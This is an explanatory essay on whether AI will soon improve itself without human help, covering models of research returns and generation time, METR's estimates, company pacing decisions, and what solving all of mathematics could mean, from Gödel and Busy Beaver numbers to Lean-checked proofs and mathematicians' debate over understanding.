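At Anthropic, code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, because the people reviewing it could not keep up. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

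METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. If the whole gain came from AI taking over research work, Amdahl's law implies that AI has taken over 50 percent of that work if it works instantly, or 56 percent if it is ten times faster than people. At the top of METR's range, a threefold pace, the share would be 67 to 74 percent. These estimates are rough because progress also depends on computing power. If a shortage of chips is holding progress back, AI may have taken over a larger share of the work than these estimates.

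A good reply is that Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed, when in practice it is shrinking. If people's share fell from 15 percent to 7.5 percent, the maximum speed-up would double to 13-fold. Anthropic has responded to the code-review bottleneck with an automated reviewer. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

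The work left to humans is largely judgment about which problem to work on, which result to trust and when to give up. Anthropic tested one part of this judgment by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

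That sample favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The models' judgment is improving, but they aren't ready to replace researchers, because they do better mainly when the researchers have chosen badly.

### When the loop would speed up by itself

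Even complete automation would not guarantee an explosion. AI that does all the research could produce a steady stream of improvements, or improvements that come more and more slowly because the easy ones run out first. A common model of the process, which Ord uses as a starting point, has a single equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is the AI's ability, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes returns to research effort, or how much the rate of improvement rises when the AI gets better. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

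In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 months |

If r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. The curve then becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The model would stop matching reality sometime earlier, but progress could be extremely fast before it does.

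Two opposing effects determine r in the economic version of this model, where A is the amount of useful work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing. A more efficient AI is like a larger research staff. Doubling the staff raises the rate of discovery, though usually by less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. But ideas become harder to find as people use up the obvious ones. If λ measures the benefit of more researchers and β the growing difficulty of new ideas, then r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 only if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. If λ is 0.6, for example, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8.

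It is very hard to tell which case applies. Measurements of AI ability are rough, and a small error near r = 1 changes the prediction from slowing growth to an explosion. The answer also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen at a steady rate, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The value of r may also change over time, so strong returns over one period do not prove that an explosion is coming.

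The formula for r also holds the supply of computing power fixed. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share the available chips. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But its supply of computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the increase is not all due to the agents. Anthropic expects that in a closed loop, the supply of computing power and the efficiency of its use would determine the pace of progress. AI could ease the constraint by choosing experiments better, an ability that has improved quickly on Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

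### The time each round takes

Ord's own contribution is to account for the time that each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI has to design its successor, which then has to be trained and tested before the next round can begin. The equation above leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI could immediately use its extra ability.

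If every round of self-improvement takes the same amount of time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Ability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the finite gain from each round. For a singularity, where ability does become infinite in a finite time, the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period.

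Three hypothetical cases show how much a minimum time per round matters. In each case, every round doubles an AI's ability and the first round takes 12 months. In the first case, every later round also takes 12 months. In the second, each round takes half as long as the last. The third is the same as the second, except that no round takes less than three months.

| Time from the start | Rounds always take 12 months | Rounds halve to a 3-month minimum | Rounds halve with no minimum |
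|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 21 months | 2-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | infinite |
| 36 months | 8-fold | 256-fold | – |

With the minimum, growth settles into doubling every three months. Someone watching the first 21 months could not tell this case from the one where growth goes to infinity.

Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time that each round of improvement takes. An AI can rewrite its own instructions and the software around it in seconds, but those changes soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, take months. A new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord therefore considers it plausible that AI progress would shift from exponential growth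 at human speed to faster exponential growth at machine speed, and later level off as improvements run out.

The intermediate stage could still be dramatic. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. But Ismail's prediction depends as much on which abilities improve as on how fast they do. Developers train current models largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. AI that improves itself this way might become superb at formal mathematics without becoming as good at choosing which cancer drug to test.

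### Reasons to expect a closed loop soon

Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and thinks the danger is grave, wrote in November 2026 that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on research automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

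The best support for dates like these comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main public evidence for METR's twofold estimate is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they also saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

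In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

The pace surprised people who had studied the question. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasters who underestimated this year's progress have some reason to predict that the next stage will come sooner.

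The remaining human work may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while great new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a system without a great researcher's judgment could still build better successors by running a very large number of competent experiments, and one of those successors might acquire the judgment that the first system lacked.

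### Reasons to expect bottlenecks

Sceptics explain the acceleration differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on AI pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic began later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

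METR's broader figures fit this account fairly well. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its estimate that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

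Further data could show what caused the acceleration in Anthropic's scores. If it was a one-time change in training, the scores should continue to rise along a straight line at the new pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should bend upwards again as the models improve.

A closed loop also needs every essential step to work because, as OpenAI notes, a failure in any part of the research process can hold up all of it. Agents that monitor training runs well but usually fail to write the code for serving models would still need people, even if their average score was high. In METR's November update, models failed at designing new tests of AI, which is the kind of open-ended work a closed loop would have to do without human help.

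Even an AI with excellent judgment would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. Anthropic accepts that computing power, electricity or chip production could be the real limit, although it considers a stall unlikely.

The evidence so far supports continued acceleration of AI research more strongly than it supports AI soon improving itself without human help. AI has clearly made parts of AI research much faster, and probably the whole of it. But the projections for 2027 depend on AI progressing about as fast on the hardest tasks as on easier ones, and the results on judgment and planning do not yet show that.

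### The decision to slow down

A trend line also leaves out the possibility that companies will choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for them to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for an industry-wide slowdown and asked for mandatory safety rules.

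On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay, in which Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted it.

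Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring a limit of this kind by law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period would set a minimum for Ord's generation time. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, at most about four rounds could fit into a year, much as in the worked example with a three-month minimum. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds, so it would hardly matter until AI could build a new model in weeks rather than months. A company could also use its older models for research during the wait.

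Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. The waiting periods would then add only 84 days in total.

The training delay may have even less effect, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the step but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

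OpenAI's experience over the summer shows why a partial restriction can achieve little. On 7 August it limited work on its Astra models to more secure systems, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59 percent less computing for a type of training on Astra-class models. But they moved most of the freed computing to other models, and the total barely changed.

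OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power that comes under new controls. It supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

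## What solving all of mathematics could mean

Ismail's third premise is that AI will solve all hard mathematical problems within a short time. Mathematicians solve a problem by proving a statement: they start from axioms, the basic assumptions of a subject, and derive the statement from them by the rules of logic. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered. "Solving mathematics" could mean at least five things, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

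1. AI settles every mathematical statement, by proving or refuting it.
2. AI proves every statement that has a proof of manageable length.
3. AI settles every open problem that people have posed.
4. AI becomes better than all human mathematicians at proving statements.
5. AI gives people an understanding of the subject.

The order is rough because understanding is a different kind of goal from proof. An AI could prove many theorems without helping people understand mathematics any better.

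Theorems from the 1930s show that it is impossible to settle every mathematical statement. Of the other goals, AI is most likely to achieve the fourth, becoming better than people at proving theorems, within a few years. It could also settle a large share, but not all, of the problems people have posed.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Most mathematicians work, at least in principle, from a standard list of axioms about sets called ZFC (the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice). Nearly all of modern mathematics follows from these axioms. In the early 20th century, the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped that a fixed list of axioms could settle every mathematical question.

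In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no list can. His first incompleteness theorem covers any axioms that meet three conditions:

- A computer can list them.
- They are strong enough for basic arithmetic with whole numbers.
- They are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them.

For any such axioms, there is a statement about whole numbers that they can neither prove nor refute. Logicians call such a statement independent. Gödel's proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

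Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof from the axioms. If the axioms proved G, then G would be false, and the proof of G could be used to show this from the same axioms, which would then contradict themselves. So consistent axioms cannot prove G, which means G is true.

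Adding G to the list as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem. The longer list still meets the three conditions, so it has an independent statement of its own.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So mathematicians can prove that ZFC is consistent only by assuming something that ZFC cannot prove.

### Undecidable questions

An AI could not escape Gödel's theorem by adopting new axioms whenever it gets stuck, as work published in 1936 shows. The American logician Alonzo Church and the British mathematician Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it follows from given axioms. A class of questions that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case is called undecidable.

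Such limits are easiest to understand through the question of whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker could answer this for any program and any input. A programmer could then write a new program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D receives its own text, the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

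An AI that runs on a computer is a program. Logicians can translate any question about whether a program stops into a statement about whole numbers. An AI that correctly settled every such statement could therefore determine, for every program, whether it stops, which no program can do. However capable the AI is, and whichever axioms it adopts, it will get some statements wrong or never answer them.

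The same limit appears in ordinary algebra. The tenth of the 23 problems Hilbert published in 1900 was to find a procedure that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such procedure exists. They showed how to turn any program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops.

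A computer can find a solution, if there is one, by trying larger and larger numbers. But if it has found nothing, there is no general way to tell whether it should continue. In 2019 Andrew Booker found three whole numbers, two of them negative, whose cubes add up to 33. Each has 16 digits, so a search that stopped at 15 digits would have missed them.

### The continuum hypothesis

Gödel's statement G is artificial and matters little to mathematicians. The first problem on Hilbert's list is a more natural example of independence. Georg Cantor showed in the 19th century that some infinite sets are larger than others. For example, there are more points on a line than whole numbers. His continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size strictly between those two.

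Gödel proved in the late 1930s that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. An AI could settle the question only by adding a new axiom, and people would then have to decide whether to accept it. Philosophers and set theorists disagree about whether the question has a definite answer.

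Whether the continuum hypothesis counts as solved depends on whether a proof of independence is enough. Over 60 years ago, Cohen completed the proof that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, so no future AI can give a yes or no answer from those axioms.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results gives people an advantage over AI. A human mathematician who works from ZFC cannot prove its independent statements either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose disagree, arguing that people can see that G is true, so the human mind must be able to do something that no program can. The usual reply is that people know only that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true. An AI can prove that conditional statement too, and people cannot prove the consistency of their own beliefs any better than an AI can.

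The theorems also do not show that any particular famous problem is unprovable. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and someone might have guessed that it was unprovable, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

Undecidability applies only to infinite classes of questions. For any list of 100 questions that each have a yes-or-no answer, some algorithm gets them all right, because one of the 2^100 possible answer sheets is correct and a program could print it. The difficulty is finding out which sheet is correct, and neither Gödel nor Turing showed that an AI would fail at that.

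Proving that a statement is independent of ZFC can sometimes show that the statement is true. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would break the rule, and a computer could check that number in finitely many steps. The conjecture could therefore be disproved in ZFC. So a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would also show that it is true.

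### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers show the boundary between provable and unprovable mathematics. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced them in 1962 using Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves, and whether the machine goes to another state or stops.

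The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape full of zeros. Machines that never stop don't count. There are only finitely many machines for each n, so S(n) is always a definite whole number.

No algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. But this version of Turing's question is also undecidable.

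| States | S(n) | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Proved |
| 2 | 6 | Proved |
| 3 | 21 | Proved |
| 4 | 107 | Proved in 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | Proved in 2024 |
| 6 | Unknown | Unsolved, with an enormous lower limit |
| 25 | Unknown | At least as hard as Goldbach's conjecture |
| 748 | Unknown | ZFC cannot prove the value |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group found S(5). There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The group reduced the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that only duplicate the behaviour of others. For each remaining machine, they had to prove either that it stops or that it never does.

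Machines that stop were easy to handle, because a computer can simply run them. For the others, contributors wrote programs that each recognised one kind of endless behaviour. Thirteen machines fitted none of these kinds and needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself. The final proof is written in a formal language called Coq, so a computer can check every step.

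Experts had been too pessimistic about these numbers. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady, who proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Most of the people who later helped prove it had no academic post.

The sixth number, S(6), is much harder to find, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as unsolved in November 2026. Finding it requires working out whether Antihydra, a six-state machine that repeatedly applies a simple arithmetical rule, ever stops. S(6) is also too large to write out. It is greater than a tower of powers of 10 whose height is another such tower, whose height is in turn a tower of eight 10s.

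With more states, machines can test famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that checks even numbers one by one and stops only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Proving the value of S(25) would involve showing whether that machine ever stops, and so whether the conjecture is true.

A 748-state machine does the same for the standard axioms themselves. According to *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021), it looks for a contradiction in ZFC, such as a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

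1. Suppose ZFC could prove that S(748) equals some particular number L.
2. ZFC could also prove what the machine does in its first L steps, since that is only a long calculation. It would show that the machine had not stopped.
3. ZFC could then conclude that the machine never stops, and so that ZFC contains no contradiction.
4. But by Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. So it cannot prove the value of S(748).

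S(748) is still a definite number, just as S(5) is. The standard axioms are too weak to identify it. Stronger axioms would prove that this machine never stops, but they would also be too weak to identify some later Busy Beaver number.

Nobody knows the smallest number of states for which ZFC cannot determine the Busy Beaver number. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gave the first explicit upper bound, 7,910 states. Others have since lowered it to 748, and claims of 636 and 432 have not yet been verified. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot determine even S(20). To settle every mathematical statement, an AI would have to give the value of every Busy Beaver number, which no program can do.

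### Finding proofs of manageable length

The second reading avoids these limits by covering only statements with a proof short enough to handle. Finding such proofs is easy to automate in principle. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, because it only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. To find a proof of up to 1,000 characters, it could generate every text up to that length and check each one.

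In practice there are far too many texts to check them all. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, texts of exactly 1,000 characters. A computer running since the Big Bang at a billion billion texts a second would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them.

The unsolved question of whether P equals NP is closely related to how much better a clever search could be. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a reasonable time, defined as at most a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in a reasonable time. "Does this statement have a proof of at most n characters?" belongs to NP, because the proof itself is the evidence. It is also among the hardest questions in NP, so an efficient method for answering it would give an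 efficient method for every other question in NP.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, before anyone had defined P or NP, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. He wrote that if the time grew only about as fast as n or n², a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

If P equals NP, there is a general method for finding proofs in a reasonable time by this definition, though it might still be useless in practice. For a proof of 1,000 characters, a method that took n^100 steps would need 10^300 steps. If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, every method, including any AI, will be too slow for some statements that have short proofs.

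But the second result would matter less than it seems. It would apply to the hardest cases without identifying them, so the statements that mathematicians care about could all be among the easier ones. It would also limit people as much as AI. Both people and current AI systems use what they have learned from earlier proofs to choose promising steps, rather than trying every text in turn.

Requiring proofs of "manageable length" also excludes some provable statements that fit on one line, because even their shortest proofs are far too long for any computer to store. Such statements exist because no general method can calculate, from a statement's length, the maximum length its shortest proof could have. If one did, a computer could search every text up to that maximum and decide whether the statement had a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

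### Settling every problem people have posed

Ismail reportedly said that AI will crack all hard mathematical problems, which is closest to the third reading. People have posed only finitely many problems, and AI has been solving them quickly. On 6 October 2026, six days before Ismail spoke, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers produced with AI. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls the release a watershed, although he finds the papers badly written and notes that some are wrong.

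Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a probability theorist who in 2022 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Duminil-Copin found that the release claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. The release had little effect in other areas. Calegari, a number theorist, saw almost no progress on the main problems of the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that connect number theory with other parts of mathematics.

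Taken literally, "every open problem" includes some that nobody can settle from the standard axioms, such as the value of the busy beaver number S(748). A supporter of Ismail's forecast could reasonably leave out such questions, or accept a proof of independence as an answer. The forecast would also need a cut-off date for the problems it covers, because solving old problems leads mathematicians to pose new ones.

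Calegari argues that mathematics would not be finished even if all its current problems were solved. He compares the idea that solving every problem in the Langlands programme would have "solved number theory" to the idea that the periodic table solved chemistry. The central problems of a field mark the edge of what people understand, and solving them opens up new areas to explore.

A precedent is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a type of symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to list them all in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, but one case took another two decades. With its famous problem gone, the field lost much of its appeal and many mathematicians moved elsewhere. Yet deep questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists.

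AI could plausibly settle most of today's best-known mathematical problems within a few years. It is much less likely to settle all of them, and the prediction fails if even one very hard problem stays unsolved.

### Becoming better than people at proving

The case for the fourth reading compares mathematics to games. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a newsletter essay from December 2025, argues in its subtitle that AI will beat people at any task with clear enough success criteria. A fuller version of the argument begins with the rules of chess and Go. They determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results without a human judge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Formal proof also has a clear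 test, because a computer can check whether each step is valid. On this argument, AI can therefore practise proving on a huge scale and should overtake people at it too.

The essay's author also proposed a personal test of finding a problem that the author could solve but the best AI models of the time could not, and estimated a 67 percent chance of finding none. That is weak evidence about research mathematics, but AI's later results have strengthened the argument.

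Chess programs have been far better than people for decades, but nobody has solved chess, which would mean knowing the result of a game played perfectly by both sides. AI could likewise outdo every mathematician, as this reading requires, and still leave most of mathematics unproved.

A proof checker also confirms only that a proof is valid, not that the formal statement matches the intended question. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) mentions cases where the formal version differed from the English text in ways readers might miss. He expects AI to become good at checking this too.

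A more serious objection is that mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and build theories to answer them, and nobody has a clear test for success at either. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives the example of Bernhard Riemann's 1850s lecture on the foundations of geometry, which set out a new way to think about curved spaces of any dimension. Einstein relied on it decades later for his general theory of relativity. Avigad, following a suggestion by Matthew Ballard, argues that no system of training by trial and reward could have judged Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too spread out and took too long to appear.

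In Avigad's view, AI has solved problems by trying countless combinations of known techniques, which current models can do because they were trained on the whole mathematical literature and do not tire. He doubts that every interesting question can be solved this way, but he accepts that AI might soon produce more original insights.

There is some evidence that AI can already find things nobody asked for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes an October 2025 experiment with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and selection. Five mathematicians wanted networks of card shuffles that maximised a certain measure of complexity. When they studied AlphaEvolve's program, they noticed that its networks had the structure of cubes in many dimensions. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, said the structure had been there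 for 50 years without anyone noticing. It was the mathematicians who recognised that AlphaEvolve's example was interesting.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) accepts that AI is arguably still worse than people at building theories and asking questions. But he thinks mathematicians would be unwise to base their future on those weaknesses, because AI is improving much faster than universities can adapt. He assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics.

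The objection about questions and theories therefore barely weakens the fourth reading, which covers only proving. AI could well surpass all human mathematicians at proving theorems within a few years, at least on problems that someone has already stated precisely. But that would not amount to solving all of mathematics, because someone would still have to decide which of the endless possible statements were worth proving. Litt gives the extreme example of a computer that automates theorem-proving by deriving every consequence of ZFC in turn, with no regard for meaning. This is possible today, but almost nothing the computer proved would interest anyone.

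### Whether answers amount to understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). According to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They objected that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

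The medallists described what normally happens after a breakthrough. Mathematicians discuss a new proof, simplify it and connect it with earlier work, until a student can learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas later become tools that everyone uses. The medallists fear that companies are announcing results too fast for this process to work, and object that rushed papers often fail to credit the earlier work they depend on.

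More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. The view was not new. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagreed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He accepted that people learn a lot from struggling with a problem, even if they fail, but he objected to ranking understanding above solving. He argued that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament was wrong.

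Two other replies appeared in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website for essays about mathematics and AI. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to master. In his view, computer-checked machine proofs simply add to the available tools.

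M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, accepted that understanding matters most but blamed mathematicians for rewarding the number of papers published instead. Universities have long judged people this way, so he found it strange to criticise machines for producing papers efficiently. András Juhász of Oxford argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

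Much of this dispute is about what mathematicians value, which evidence cannot settle, but whether fast solving reduces understanding is a factual question. Litt has described a scenario in which it could, though he stresses that it is not a prediction. In it, mathematicians are still rewarded for publishing papers, so they use AI to produce several a day that nobody reads, including the supposed authors. They stop discussing unfinished work in case someone else completes it with AI. Students no longer learn to do research, and progress stalls even though AI is better than people at mathematics. Several colleagues have already told Litt that they won't talk about their unfinished work.

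Others have proposed ways to avoid this. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests that universities give academic credit for original explanations of why an idea works, as they now do for new proofs. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) criticises the current emphasis on solving open problems automatically and wants people to use AI to support the mathematical community and its understanding.

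The computer scientist Amit Sahai makes the most ambitious proposal in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He expects AI to produce more important ideas than today's mathematicians can absorb. He imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year studying one set of AI-generated ideas with AI's help. If only a tenth of OpenAI's 700 papers deserved a year of this kind of study, they would occupy 70 groups for a year.

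Sahai gives the example of an AI that designs a huge fusion power plant based on principles nobody has thought of before. The AI might prove that the design is safe, but the proof would apply only to a model of the plant. People would still need to judge whether the model matched the real plant before agreeing to build it. Sahai takes seriously the view that AI should make that judgment too, but he rejects it because people would then be relying on reasons that no human community understood.

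AI can already help people understand mathematics by explaining a proof or finding a simpler one. But people would still have to learn what AI had found, and they learn at a human pace. Of the four readings that remain possible, the one that requires people to understand the whole subject is therefore likely to take longest. Faster AI could increase the backlog of results that people have yet to learn.

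## What AI has solved in mathematics and what is still open

*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in mid-2025. By the end of November 2026, AI had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. One of the Millennium Prize results and several hundred smaller results were already public when Ismail spoke on 12 October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 39 days later.

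### How AI works with a proof checker

Most of the biggest results come with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which theorem statements and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Proofs can use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

A model and Lean can work together in a loop:

1. Someone, often the model itself, writes the problem as a formal statement.
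2. The model proposes a proof, or part of one.
3. Lean checks it. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed.
4. The model revises the proof and submits it again.

A model can also work out a proof in ordinary mathematical language and translate it into Lean at the end.

Because Lean rejects wrong proofs automatically and with little computation, a model can be useful even if it rarely succeeds. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is correct is about 63 percent. Without a checker, an expert might have to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find the right one, and the errors could be hard to spot.

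Because Lean cannot catch a misstated problem, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses four criteria for trusting a proof:

- The formal statement matches the original problem.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
- Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

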